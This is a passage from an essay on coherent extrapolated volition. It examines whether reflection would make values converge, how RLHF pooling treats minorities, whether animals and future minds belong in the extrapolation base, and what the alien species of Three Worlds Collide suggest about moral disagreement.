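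Minority views sometimes became majority views. Tessler and colleagues ran a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to reflect the British population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent, while opinions on Brexit did not change. They found some evidence of opinions shifting in the same direction on five of the nine questions, though they describe this analysis as exploratory.

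Endorsing a statement is a weaker test than CEV's. A participant may approve of a text because it describes the quarrel fairly, which Tessler and colleagues call "settled disagreement". The preservers and the settlers could both sign a statement that a third of humanity wants the planets left alone, but the machine would still have to decide whether to let anyone land. Participants also spent only about 15 minutes on each question, without experts or fact-checking, so the experiments provide little evidence about what longer thought would do. Later evidence is thin. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, which discusses the Habermas Machine, notes that few researchers had tested how well language models support deliberation.

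### Philosophers after years of reflection

Professional philosophers have had much more time, know the main arguments on both sides, and criticise one another's work for decades. In 2020, Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 of them to answer up to 100 questions, and 1,785 completed the survey (*Philosophers on Philosophy*, 2023).

On the general theory of right and wrong, 37 per cent of respondents accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, which starts from good character. Another 32 per cent favoured deontology, which starts from duties, and 31 per cent favoured consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. Some chose more than one. These proportions are about the same as those of the three groups that disagree about the planets. Respondents agreed more on particular cases. If a runaway trolley were about to kill five people, 63 per cent would divert it towards one person instead,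 and 13 per cent would not. About 72 per cent of those asked about capital punishment thought it impermissible.

Bourget and Chalmers had run a smaller survey in 2009, and some philosophers answered both. Among them, no answer gained or lost more than 5.9 percentage points in eleven years. The largest change was towards refusing to divert the trolley, a minority view. These are net figures, so many individuals could have changed their minds in opposite directions without affecting them.

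The survey is the best evidence here that intelligent, informed people can keep disagreeing, but it may overstate how much disagreement would survive extrapolation. A philosopher can build a career by defending an unusual position, and an extrapolated person would have no such incentive. Questions that philosophers have settled also tend to drop out of philosophy, so a survey of current disputes leaves them out. In other respects the survey probably understates human disagreement. Bourget and Chalmers included no questions from non-Western traditions, and their respondents mostly share a language and a style of argument. Only 23 per cent of those invited completed the survey, although correcting for gender and specialism changed few results by more than three points.

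Eleven years is also short compared with the period of growth Yudkowsky imagines. But a designer who expects convergence needs some reason to think that the next thousand years of thought will produce agreement when the last decade did not. Bourget and Chalmers say it is unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth.

### What pooled comparisons leave out

If disagreement survives, the method of combining people's views determines what happens to those in the minority. AI companies already combine views on a large scale through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Engineers pool these labels, without a record of who preferred what, and use them to fit a reward model that scores answers. They then train the AI to produce answers with higher scores.

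Take again the plan that fails by 30 units, with 90 people gaining 1 each and 10 people losing 12. Suppose now that the machine only sees which option people mark when they compare the plan with doing nothing. The standard model assumes that people choose more reliably when more is at stake. If someone gains d units from the plan, the probability that she marks it as better is

1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Each of the 90 marks the plan 73 per cent of the time, because d is 1. For each of the ten, d is −12, so the probability is almost zero. The plan therefore wins 0.9 × 0.73, or about 66 per cent, of the comparisons, and the reward model gives it the higher score. The figure would still be about 66 per cent if each of the ten lost 8 units, or a thousand. Once a person is nearly certain to mark one option, a stronger preference barely changes her labels, so collecting more of them would not reveal how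 much she cares.

With more than two options, the pooled result has the faults of the Borda count. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proved that standard reward models implicitly rank options by this rule when the people who label them disagree. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) showed that the majority's favorite can lose. For example, three of five people rank blue first, red second and green third, while the other two rank red first, green second and blue third. Counting every pairwise win gives red 7, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins although most people prefer blue. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists both "majority dissatisfaction" and "minority erasure" among the failures to expect from RLHF.

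Some recent repairs help only majorities. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects pairwise majorities if a single person labels each comparison. It also reports that Hollender and Kraiczy found a way to secure this in 2026 by giving the comparisons different weights. Blue would then beat red, but the ten people who lose 12 units each would be no better off, since a majority prefers the plan.

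Researchers also disagree about how badly RLHF does overall. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work by Gölz and colleagues that measures how far a training method can fall short of the greatest total welfare. Oko and colleagues are more favourable, calling RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner" in the title of a 2026 paper cited in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026). A small group can still do very badly even when total welfare is high.

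Some of this harm is avoidable, because an AI can often give different people different answers. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) distinguishes preferences that a system can personalise, such as pizza toppings, from judgements that must affect all its users, such as the fate of the planets. Pooling preferences also raises the question of standing, meaning whose preferences count. The people who label the training data are in effect the AI's extrapolation base, although their preferences are not extrapolated. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that if the labels come from an unrepresentative group of contractors, the AI will not follow society's preferences.

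### A labeller drawn at random

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that training a model on pooled labels has the same average effect on everyone's welfare as picking one labeller at random for each question and doing what that person would choose. The proof assumes that a person's preference between two answers depends on measurable features of the answers, with weights that differ from person to person, and that the questions people label resemble those the model later faces.

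If the labellers make no errors and the same people label every kind of question, this lottery is the same as the random dictator in Parliamentary CEV, but without the bargaining. Labellers cannot trade votes as the vegans' delegates could, so a vegan 5 per cent would get their way about one time in twenty on every question, whether or not they cared about it.

The lottery at least gives the minority's option some chance of being chosen. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare against a coin toss between the two options. With the 90 and the ten, a model trained on error-free labels would choose the plan 90 per cent of the time, so total welfare would be (0.9 − 0.5) × (−30) = −12. Always rejecting the plan would give +15. Always choosing it would give −15, and a model gets closer to this as engineers make it choose the higher-scoring answer more often. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that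 this change helps people whose preferences agree with the model's scores and harms people whose preferences conflict with them.

They also prove that the lottery can fall short of the best total by an arbitrarily large factor. In the worst cases, as in this example, a small group cares intensely and a large majority cares slightly and wants the opposite. They found no such cases in the real data they examined, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and answers from language models. But some of the 2,387 people who had compared language-model answers would still have been worse off than if the model had chosen at random. This happened under pooled training, a random dictator, and even a rule that maximised total welfare.

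The proposed remedy is to maximise total welfare while keeping each person's welfare at or above a chosen floor. This gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below it. In the language-model data, everyone stayed at or above the floor, but average welfare fell as the floor rose. A strict floor can produce deadlock on a single question. If a plan helps ninety people and hurts ten, and nobody may do worse than under a coin toss between the plan and doing nothing, the machine can only toss the coin, because any change in the odds that helps one group hurts the other. A floor works better over many questions, when a group that loses on one can gain on another.

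All these calculations use people's present choices, and the welfare figures are estimates based on those choices, not reports of how people fared. They therefore don't show what idealised people would want. But the proofs hold whether or not the labellers are wise, so idealising people would not fix a bad way of combining their preferences. A CEV could avoid pooling by modelling each person separately, but it would again need a common scale for the strength of their preferences.

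A floor also protects people regardless of why they would lose. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that the few people who needed its protection caused large welfare losses for everyone else. For designers worried about such losses, they describe a second rule that limits how much one person's inclusion may reduce the welfare of the rest. It takes weight away from people whose inclusion would exceed that limit, so the two rules can conflict over the same person. The floor would give extra weight both to a dissenter with a serious objection and to a fanatic who is miserable whenever heretics are left in peace, while the second rule would take weight away from both.

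## Animals in the extrapolation base

A welfare floor would protect animals only if the machine counted their welfare, and a parliament only if they had a delegate in it. CEV meets neither condition, although pigs have a great deal at stake in what a superintelligence does about farming. On Arbital, Yudkowsky gives three reasons for leaving animals out and concedes that two of them would also justify leaving out most of humanity.

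### Why the machine would start with humans

Yudkowsky argues that if the programmers include all mammals from the start, they risk building in a mistake that may be impossible to undo, because people might have concluded after long reflection that mammals should have no say in Earth's future. If the programmers start with humans alone, the extrapolation can settle the question. The machine will give mammals a say if nearly everyone would conclude on reflection that they deserve one. If people would not conclude this, he argues, including mammals was not right in the first place.

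That last step depends on his theory that "right", when a speaker uses it, means what that speaker's own extrapolated volition would favour. A vegan's extrapolated volition might favour including mammals even if most other people's did not. On his theory, she would then be correct to say that the machine should include them, and humanity's verdict would show only that she was in a minority.

Yudkowsky also points out that caring about an animal's welfare is different from giving it power. People can want pigs to live without pain and still not want pigs' idealised preferences to shape the future, because nobody knows what those preferences would be. He imagines the animals outvoting humanity and choosing a world in which they rule as God-Emperors over other, suffering animals.

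His remaining reason is political. He thinks the programmers have no particular reason to side with either the people who care about animals or those who don't. Putting animals in the base would give those who care what they want without using any of their influence, while leaving animals out means they must use some of it to protect them, as the vegans did in the parliament. Yudkowsky considers leaving animals out fair and hopes it will prevent a fight over who controls the machine. Animals do not sponsor the project, permit it or get angry about being excluded. "Everyone alive", by which he means every living human, is also a Schelling point, an option that people can settle on without negotiation because it stands out.

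Yudkowsky relies on the political reason because the other two arguments for leaving out chimpanzees would also justify leaving out France. The first is that the builders could be wrong to think that outsiders deserve a say, and if they are right, their own extrapolated volitions will reach the same conclusion and add the outsiders later. The second is that the builders could care about outsiders' welfare while fearing some horror in outsiders' volitions. The contributors' vote, which Yudkowsky designed as a safeguard against a horrifying result, does not favour a base of humans only, because the contributors could also vote on a CEV that included animals.

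### Infants, tribes and chimpanzees

Infants and uncontacted tribes do not sponsor or permit the project either, yet Yudkowsky includes them. He says that ignoring powerless people who are alive seems much more like the act of a "jerk" than ignoring those who are dead. The living will be present in the future that the machine shapes. Relatives of infants and tribe members might be offended if they were left out, and including them keeps the boundary simple.

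Most of the reasons for including all humans also apply to chimpanzees. They are powerless, and those alive now may live to see what the AI does. Animal advocates would take offence if chimpanzees were excluded, whereas an uncontacted tribe may have no relatives outside the forest to complain. Only simplicity clearly favours limiting the base to humans. Moret replies that simplicity does not make a proposal morally better, since extrapolating a single person would be simpler still.

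But simplicity matters if the aim is an agreement that holds. If the builders left out a remote tribe because it had no power, every other weak group would have reason to fear being next. A rule that includes all living humans removes that fear and requires little sacrifice. Leaving out chimpanzees would give few people the same fear, and "all sentient beings" is a much vaguer boundary, because people disagree about whether crabs, insects and computer programs are sentient.

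This is probably the best defence of Yudkowsky's position, but it includes the tribe only to reassure everyone else. If the builders could convince everybody that they would exclude only this tribe, they would have no political reason to include it. Most people would still think the exclusion wrong, presumably because the machine will affect the tribe's members and they have lives to lose. Someone can make the same claim on behalf of a chimpanzee.

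A commenter on the Arbital entry adds that a scheme meant to prevent conflict should give each person enough influence to keep them from abandoning it. Equal weight for everyone would greatly reduce the influence of researchers, investors and regulators, who are best able to wreck the scheme. A purely political argument would therefore favor giving them more weight than infants, which Yudkowsky does not want.

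### Moret's alternative

Moret calls his proposal sentientist CEV. The machine would aim at what all present and future sentient beings it can affect would agree they want if they had much longer to think in better conditions. He counts a being as sentient if it can have experiences that feel good or bad. The base would include farm animals, wild animals and any digital minds with this capacity.

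Moret compares the risk of basing CEV only on humans to the risk of basing it only on men. Even if men might come to value women's interests equally after ideal reflection, women would have good reason to reject the scheme, because they would suffer if men didn't. Moret thinks the risk is worse for animals, because humans tend to care most about those who are close and similar to them, and already inflict immense suffering on animals for the small pleasure of eating them. He asks readers to imagine a world in which men had treated everyone else as humans treat farm animals, tormenting them throughout their lives and killing nearly all of them before adulthood. Few people in that world would trust men to have goodwill towards them, even after extrapolation.

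Farming is weaker evidence than it seems of how people would treat animals if a superintelligence existed. People farm animals because they want cheap meat, and a superintelligence could presumably provide meat without the animals. Yudkowsky therefore expects that few people would gain much from hurting animals in such a future, and that even a small group who strongly objected could prevent it. The danger is greater where suffering comes with something people would still want.

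Moret describes several cases of this kind. People who love nature might spread wildlife to other planets, where most animals could live short and painful lives, as he thinks most wild animals do on Earth. Microbes on a badly cleaned spacecraft could start the same process by accident. A superintelligence might run detailed simulations of human history or evolution containing minds that suffer. It might also build programs for its own use that can feel pain, because pain is an effective way to guide behaviour. Any of these could cause what he and others call astronomical suffering, meaning far more suffering than has ever occurred on Earth.

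Animals and digital minds are also easier to harm on this scale than the people a men-only CEV would leave out. Copying a digital mind may take few resources. A population of suffering animals sustains itself without help, while suffering humans try to escape or seize control, or they stop having children. People who would stop if they knew they were causing pain can also carry on because they aren't sure that an insect or a program feels pain.

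Moret gives no probability for any of these outcomes. He says only that the chance is not negligible and that the harm would be so great that even a small chance matters. That is reason enough for the programmers to worry about the choice of base, but not enough to determine how much other risk they should accept to widen it.

He argues similarly that the programmers should count any being with a non-negligible chance of sentience, because some chance of harming it is worse than none. Given the same uncertainty, Yudkowsky would leave such beings out at first and wait until humanity has reflected. The two are guarding against different mistakes. Wrongly including a being may give some control of the future, perhaps permanently, to something with no interests. A being wrongly left out may suffer without anyone having to take notice, and it must rely on the included humans to correct the mistake.

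### A thousand minds that are easy to please

Most of the beings that Moret wants to protect do not exist yet. Moret shows that it would be disastrous to include them in the obvious way, which is for the machine to consider everyone it expects to exist after each action and choose the action that satisfies them best.

Suppose only ten beings exist, and all of them want to go on living in their forest. The machine could leave the forest alone, or it could clear the forest and build computers to run 1,000 new minds, each of which wants only for a particular light to stay on.

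| Action | Existing beings satisfied | New minds satisfied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the forest | 10 of 10 | none exist | 10 |
| Build the computers | 0 of 10 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 1,000 |

A machine that maximised the total would build the computers, thereby creating the voters who approve of its decision. Maximising the average would help in this case, because leaving the forest satisfies 100 per cent of those who would exist, while building the computers satisfies about 99 per cent. But if one of the ten disliked the forest, leaving it alone would satisfy only 90 per cent, and the machine would clear it.

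Moret's rule is that the machine should always do what best fulfils the coherent extrapolated volition of the beings that exist at the time. All ten oppose the computers, so the machine leaves the forest alone. If they have children, the machine adds the children to the base once they exist. The ten know this in advance, so they have reason to think carefully about whom they bring into existence.

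The rule stops the machine from choosing its own voters, but it does not stop some existing beings from choosing new ones. Suppose six of the ten want to clear the forest for other reasons and four want to keep it. If a bare majority can decide, the six can have the machine create 1,000 minds that agree with them and win the next vote 1,006 to 4. A strict test of coherence would let the four block this, so Moret's answer to who counts depends on how the machine combines their volitions.

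His rule would help the minds that the selfish 80 per cent wanted to create and torture. These minds would enter the base as soon as they existed, and he expects their horror to make the machine intervene almost at once. They would still have no say in whether anyone created them. This matters most for actions that are hard to reverse. If people sent microbes to a distant planet, the animals that evolved there a billion years later would count only if the machine was still watching and could reach them. The existing beings might also use their power under CEV to replace the procedure with one that admits no newcomers.

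### Predators, insects and the vote

Yudkowsky's fear of strange animal preferences is most plausible for predators, since an idealised tiger might still want to hunt. Moret replies that the tiger's prey would be in the base too. The wish to escape unbearable suffering is probably the strongest wish any sentient being can have, so the prey's volitions would far outweigh the tiger's.

The reply depends on adding up the wishes of many individuals, which also gives insects enormous power. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) show that this is so even if each insect counts for very little. Suppose that concern for a being should be proportional to its capacity for pleasure and pain, and that an insect has a millionth of a human's capacity. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, so together they count as much as 10¹³ humans, more than a thousand times the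 human population. Even if there is only a 10 per cent chance that insects are sentient, they still outweigh humanity by about a hundred to one.

An extrapolation base weighted in this way would give humans less than 1 per cent of the influence. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong mention the insects and other animals that die in London every year, and note that a panel with seats for every sentient species might disagree sharply with a panel of citizens about which precautions were proportionate. A designer could instead give each species an equal share, but humans would then have only one share among millions.

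She could also give humans extra weight because their minds are more sophisticated. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reply that future AIs with still more sophisticated minds would then deserve priority over humans. They find it suspiciously self-serving to set the decisive threshold just below the human level and allow no higher one.

Moret also considers the objection that sentientist CEV is undemocratic, since most people would probably vote against it. He answers with the principle from democratic theory that everyone affected by a decision has a claim to a say in it. He adds that people choosing a base some generations ago would have left out many powerless humans, and that they would have done better to follow the moral arguments than what seemed acceptable at the time. He also asks why anyone should insist on excluding animals if human volitions would protect them anyway. The exclusion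 matters only if the machine would treat animals differently when their volitions were left out of the base.

Critics who debated the paper with Moret accuse him of assuming what he needs to prove. The comparison with a men-only CEV works only if animals have moral standing as women do, and someone who denies this will see nothing wrong with leaving them out. The critics say that CEV already takes account of that standing if humans would recognise it on reflection, and they ask where else it could come from if humans would not.

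The charge is partly fair, since Moret does not try to prove that animals matter and relies instead on wide agreement among philosophers that sentience is enough for a being to matter morally. But the men in a men-only CEV could argue as the critics do, saying that their extrapolated volitions will include women if women matter, and asking where else women's standing could come from. One critic answers that women, unlike animals, can organise and refuse to cooperate. That answer relies again on the political agreement, and it is hard to explain on that basis why anyone should count an uncontacted tribe for its own sake.

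Moret does not recommend sentientist CEV all things considered, because an attempt to build it might go wrong in ways that a less ambitious goal would avoid. For example, a machine that valued digital minds might create huge numbers of them and then fail to recognise their suffering. An error might also reverse the goal, so that the machine maximised what sentient beings wanted to avoid. And if powerful people strongly preferred a humans-only scheme, pressing for a wider one could provoke a backlash that left animals worse off.

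### Whether an idealised squirrel is still the squirrel

Moret sees no reason in principle why a machine that can extrapolate human minds could not extrapolate simpler ones. A squirrel cannot reflect on its values, but no human can work out her own extrapolated volition either. In both cases, the machine models the mind and adds the missing knowledge and ability to the model.

Some questions about what an animal would want are easy to answer. If a squirrel knew that the bank where it buries its nuts was about to flood, it would bury them somewhere else. As with Fred's diamond, the machine can find the answer by correcting a factual mistake and keeping the squirrel's present wants the same.

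The other clauses of CEV are much harder to apply to a squirrel. As far as anyone knows, a squirrel has no wish to be a different sort of squirrel, so "more the people we wished we were" gives the machine no direction. "Grown up farther together" does not specify whether the squirrel should grow up among squirrels or among humans, which would presumably produce very different minds. A squirrel also has no opinion about methods of extrapolation, so it cannot object to one as Fred can. The programmers would have to fill these gaps, and the squirrel's "volition" about the future of the solar system would depend mainly on how they did it.

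Yudkowsky noticed a similar difficulty with infants in 2004. He feared that extrapolating a six-month-old purely from its own mind would turn it into a kind of super-infant that never became human. He wrote that the idea that infants will grow into human adults comes from genes and parents and is not in the infant's psychology. He suggested that humanity might require such minds to grow up before they decide where to go next.

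An infant's normal adulthood can guide the extrapolation. Normal development offers no such guide for raising a squirrel to human intelligence, so designers would have to choose one of many minds that it could never have become without help. But a person with a severe lifelong cognitive disability may be in much the same position, and CEV counts her. Designers who exclude squirrels for this reason therefore need a different reason for including her.

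The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that CEV would in effect replace humanity with an enhanced version designed by an AI. Moret answers that the machine upgrades only its models of people and animals and leaves the real ones as they are. If the extrapolated volitions later favoured enhancing a real squirrel, he thinks it could remain the same individual. On one theory of identity, an animal continues to exist as long as its metabolism does. On another, it needs psychological continuity, which a gradual change could preserve if the squirrel kept its memories and many of its old desires. For humans, this theory also requires the person to choose each step freely. A squirrel cannot do this, so Moret borrows a weaker condition, that the process must not undermine the squirrel's control over its life.

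An enhanced squirrel might be the same individual as the original, but the machine would use the preferences it models for the enhanced squirrel to decide what happens to the unenhanced one. On Carlsmith's view, an idealised self has authority over someone only if that person chooses to defer to it, and a squirrel can't make that choice.

The programmers could avoid much of the problem by extrapolating animals only a short distance. The machine would record what an animal seeks and avoids, and correct for facts the animal doesn't know. Moret says that even the simplest sentient being wants good experiences and wants to be free of bad ones, and his argument about astronomical suffering relies only on this claim. This limited extrapolation would not give a pig political ambitions, so no pig would seek absolute power. But the machine would count considered judgements for humans and little more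 than welfare for animals, so "volition" would mean different things for the two groups. The problem of numbers would also remain. Field mice, for example, are very numerous, and their aversion to the plough would count against growing crops.

### How far human concern extends

How much animals would gain from being included in the extrapolation base depends on how well a humans-only CEV would treat them. Psychologists have tested how ordinary people weigh humans against animals and whether this changes as people grow up or think harder.

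In two studies, Wilks and Caviola (2021) asked 622 people, adults and children aged five to nine, to choose between saving humans and saving dogs or pigs. Almost all the adults chose to save one human over even 100 animals. The children often chose several dogs over one human, and most chose ten pigs over one human. In the first study, according to the Association for Psychological Science, the humans and animals were on two sinking boats. With one human on one boat and one dog on the other, 35 per cent of the children chose the human and 28 per cent chose the dog. Caviola and Wilks (2025) again found children in Western settings less inclined than adults to put humans first, though adults may partly be giving more weight to intelligence than to species.

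The clause about growing up farther together assumes that people's values improve as they mature together. In these studies, older participants gave animals less priority. They may have absorbed a prejudice or learned something true about how much a human life contains. The dilemma also measures only whom people would rescue first. Someone who would save one human before 100 pigs can still think it wrong to cage a pig for cheaper bacon, and a superintelligence would rarely face such a choice between lives.

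*Liking but Devaluing Animals* (Caviola and Capraro, 2020) tested the effect of thought more directly, in experiments with 3,288 people. Participants told to deliberate favoured humans over animals more, and dogs over other animals less, than participants told to think emotionally. Deliberation therefore seems to make people more impartial among animals but more partial to humans. A few minutes of prompted thought is very different from the years of reflection in CEV, but the result counts against assuming that more thought automatically widens concern.

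More knowledge might do more to help animals. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) reports that people care more about beings they regard as sentient, and that past extensions of concern to animals and marginalised groups tended to come with a greater readiness to attribute sentience to them. Correcting mistakes about what crabs or insects feel could therefore help them. It would do less for pigs, since many people already accept that pigs can suffer and eat them anyway.

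Surveys about artificial minds show the same mixture of sympathy and reluctance. In a 2023 survey described in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), the public expressed more moral concern for sentient AIs than the researchers or a group of forecasters had predicted. Participants tended to support basic protections, but they tended not to say they would join a demonstration against mistreatment. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) cautions that a similar survey on factory farming failed to replicate. Sympathy without a sense of obligation may also achieve little. In three studies with 1,256 people, reported in *Deconstructing the Moral Circle*, participants granted moral rights more readily than they accepted obligations, and only the obligations reliably predicted intentions to help. In a humans-only parliament, animals would therefore need people who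 were willing to give something up for them.

The philosopher Jeff Sebo has spent years on the question, and his work suggests where long reflection can lead. His book *The Moral Circle* (2025) argues that humanity should extend moral consideration much further than it does now. *The Edge of the Moral Circle* (Sebo, 2024) aims to show that many views in ethics and science support a non-negligible chance that a vast number of beings matter. A review from WellBeing International puts his threshold at roughly one in a thousand. The review also describes a thought experiment in which a reader shares a flat with two people who look and behave like anyone else, then learns that one is a Neanderthal and the other is a robot with a brain made of silicon chips. A reader who had lived with them as equals would presumably hesitate to treat either as an object.

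Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that Sebo's principles have more radical implications than his advice. He takes seriously the views that all beings who matter have an equal stake in life, that species should make no difference and that the value of many lives adds up. If all of these are true, one should let a runaway trolley hit one human stranger rather than two ants. In a 2023 article from a utilitarian standpoint, Sebo accepts that a large population of ants could in principle be better than a population of humans, if the ants had more total pleasure. But he thinks humans may give themselves some priority for now, because they have special ties to one another and must look after themselves before they can look after others. He adds that they might later have a duty to spend most of their resources on other beings.

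Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong doubt that these practical considerations justify such moderate advice, but they do not say that readers should accept the radical conclusion. Someone who is certain that two ants do not outweigh a person can reject one of the principles instead. Two people who know the same facts and follow the argument equally well could therefore reach opposite conclusions. Extrapolated humanity might divide in the same way. CEV would then fail to cohere on how much animals count, and the machine would leave things as they are, so pigs would remain on factory farms.

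## Meeting an alien civilisation with its own values

Unlike animals, an alien civilisation might argue with people about morality and build a superintelligence of its own. After long reflection, it might still want things that horrify humans. Arbital's version of CEV leaves both aliens and animals out of the extrapolation base, on the grounds that human volitions can add others later. Yudkowsky explored such a meeting in his 2009 short novel *Three Worlds Collide*, written partly to illustrate his views on what moral words mean.

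### What each species wants

In the first part, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, a human research ship visits the remains of an exploded star and meets a ship crewed by crystalline, insect-like creatures. A parent may have a hundred children, and the adults eat all but about one. The children have full-sized brains and can talk, and they protest and scream as the adults eat them. Their parents love them and consider overcoming that love the noblest of sacrifices. The human crew call these aliens Babyeaters.

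The Babyeaters' ancestors spawned hundreds of young at a time. They took up farming early and kept the young in shared pens, but could not grow enough food for them all. Each adult gained by putting more children in the pen, while the tribe gained if the adults ate some of the children and fed the survivors better. Tribes therefore punished anyone who hid a child or spared her own. The emotions that led them to enforce this rule later came to support honour, friendship and loyalty as well. The Babyeater word for "good" literally means "to eat children", and the symbol for "wrong" is also the symbol for mercy.

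Yudkowsky has said that he needed baby-eating aliens for the plot and worked out their biology afterwards, so the story is no evidence that such a species exists. But the civilisation it describes is peaceful, scientific and moral by its own standards, which makes it a harder case than a race of monsters.

A third ship then arrives from a more advanced species, the Superhappies, who have almost abolished pain among themselves and cannot bear to see it in others. The humans want the Babyeaters to stop eating their children. The Babyeaters think every decent species eats its children. The Superhappies want to end the Babyeater children's suffering. They also want humans to give up physical pain, embarrassment and heartbreak, which they see much as humans see the eating of children.

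The Superhappies propose to change all three species. The Babyeaters would eat their young only before the young became sentient, and humans would stop feeling pain. In return, humans and Superhappies would both have extra infants and eat them before they became sentient, and the Superhappies would take up human art and humour. The Babyeaters refuse, so the Superhappies decide to change them by force. Yudkowsky wrote two endings, one in which humanity undergoes the changes and another in which the crew blow up a star to cut the Superhappies off from human space, killing billions of people who live around it.

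### Why more facts would not settle the quarrel

Some of what the Babyeaters believe is false, and extrapolation would correct it. In their science fiction, wise old aliens explain that no species can become sentient and cooperative without eating its children, and that any species that did would destroy itself in wars. The existence of humans refutes the first claim. The Babyeaters also have the concept of a "reasonable mistake". They once killed everyone who held a wrong theory, but came to accept that a large group can go wrong through lack of data. They might come to see humans as mistaken in this way and leave them in peace.

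These corrections do not affect the main disagreement. The Babyeaters know that their children suffer, because the children tell them so. They also know that they no longer need to eat them to prevent starvation, since their technology would let them limit births to one. They considered this and chose to continue. The humans learn how the custom arose and are no less horrified. The science fiction writer Peter Watts notes in *In Praise of Baby-Eating* that the crew have more trouble than one might expect explaining why the custom is wrong.

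Someone on the crew asks whether they could persuade the Babyeaters that eating their babies is wrong. The ship's psychologist thinks success might be a disaster. The Babyeaters have no concept of forgiveness, so if they came to see themselves as guilty of such a crime, they would hunt one another down until none were left.

Humans and Superhappies are in much the same position. All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis* points out that the usual objections to a life of pure pleasure do not apply to the Superhappies, who have friends, invent things, explore and were eager to meet new species. A human who wants to keep her capacity for grief therefore has to say that she values something about grief itself, since she cannot argue that a painless life must be idle or lonely. The Superhappies may understand this value perfectly well without sharing it.

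An extrapolation of the Babyeaters would also depend on which Babyeaters it included. Yudkowsky includes infants and small children when extrapolating humans. The same rule would include the Babyeater children in the pens, who might outnumber the adults many times over. These children do not want to be eaten. But CEV is based on what people would want if they had "grown up farther together", and a Babyeater child who grew up among Babyeaters would presumably approve of the custom, as the surviving adults do. The machine could therefore report near-unanimous support for eating the children, including from the children themselves. A designer who extrapolated the children only as far as their wish to live would get the opposite result.

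### What the word "right" refers to

Yudkowsky's theory of morality explains how humans and Babyeaters could agree on every fact and still be in conflict. On Arbital he tries to reconcile two observations. Murder would not become right if people started wanting to commit it, yet its wrongness is not found anywhere in the stars or mountains. He proposes that a person's extrapolated volition gives her word "right" its meaning, and so fixes the question she is asking when she wonders what is right. The answer to that question then no longer depends on her brain. If a pill made everybody enjoy murder, murder would still be wrong, because "right", as people use the word today, would still refer to what today's volitions favour.

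If human volitions largely converge, humans are all asking roughly the same question, and "right" refers to something they share. A clever Babyeater could learn to use the human word correctly, work out that eating children is wrong in the human sense, and continue to eat them. It would not be making a mistake, because it never set out to do what humans call right. Likewise, a human could learn exactly which acts the Babyeater word for "good" covers without wanting to perform them.

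Arbital compares people who disagree about morality to two scientists, Millikan and Nannikan, who disagree about whether the mass of an electron is 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ or 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴ grams. Neither would accept an AI that believed the other's figure, or a compromise of 9.1 × 10⁻³¹, which neither of them believes. But both could accept an AI that worked out the answer by weighing the evidence properly. CEV is supposed to be a similar method for morality. The comparison works only if the people who disagree are asking the same question, and Yudkowsky thinks it unlikely that even all humans are. On his theory, humans and Babyeaters are asking different questions, so no investigation would lead them to agree. But compromise makes more sense for them than for the scientists, because two parties who want different things can often both do better by making concessions.

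### Parfit, Street and the bees

Moral realists think that humans and Babyeaters are asking the same question and that the Babyeaters have the wrong answer. Derek Parfit defended this kind of view in *On What Matters* (2011). He held that some things give people reasons to act whatever they want, and that truths about these reasons, like the truths of mathematics, are not facts about anyone's psychology. His best-known example is a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except those that will fall on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, even if the man had thought about it carefully and was content with it. A realist can say the same of a Babyeater who knows what its children feel and does not count their agony as a reason to stop eating them.

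Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) argues that evolution makes this position hard to hold. Natural selection has shaped what humans value. For example, people care for their children and return favours because creatures that did so left more descendants. Street asks how this influence relates to the moral truths that realists believe in. If there is no relation, evolution pushed human judgements in directions unrelated to the truth, and only an enormous coincidence could have brought them near it. If there is a relation, realists need to say that humans evolved to detect moral truths because detecting them helped their ancestors survive. Street thinks this is poor science. Valuing one's children leads to more descendants whether or not children are valuable, so the explanation doesn't need moral truths.

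In 1871, Charles Darwin wrote that he thought if people were reared like hive bees, unmarried women would consider it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, and nobody would think of interfering. A moral realist must explain why human evolution led towards moral truth while that of the bees or the Babyeaters led away from it.

The philosopher David Enoch replies that if survival is good, creatures' values would tend to match the truth, because evolution makes them value what helps them survive, even though it doesn't select for true values. But a Babyeater philosopher could equally argue that its approval of thinning the pens is roughly right, because the custom helped its ancestors survive. Realists can also reply that reason can correct evolved values, as it corrected human intuitions about physics. This is a better answer, and it implies that the values of careful thinkers of every species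 will become more similar.

Parfit also thought that people would come to hold similar beliefs about reasons if they knew the relevant facts, used the same normative concepts, followed the arguments and were not subject to any distorting influence. He accepted that disagreement under these conditions would count against his view. His claim is hard to apply to Babyeaters because it requires shared normative concepts, and their concept of goodness grew out of eating children.

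For CEV, it matters more whether species converge than whether moral realism is true. If reflection leads the Babyeaters to see that eating children is wrong and to stop valuing the custom, then a human CEV and a Babyeater CEV will agree in the end. But the Babyeaters might discover a moral truth and then ignore it. A machine that followed their volitions would then go on providing children to eat, just as it would if Yudkowsky were right.

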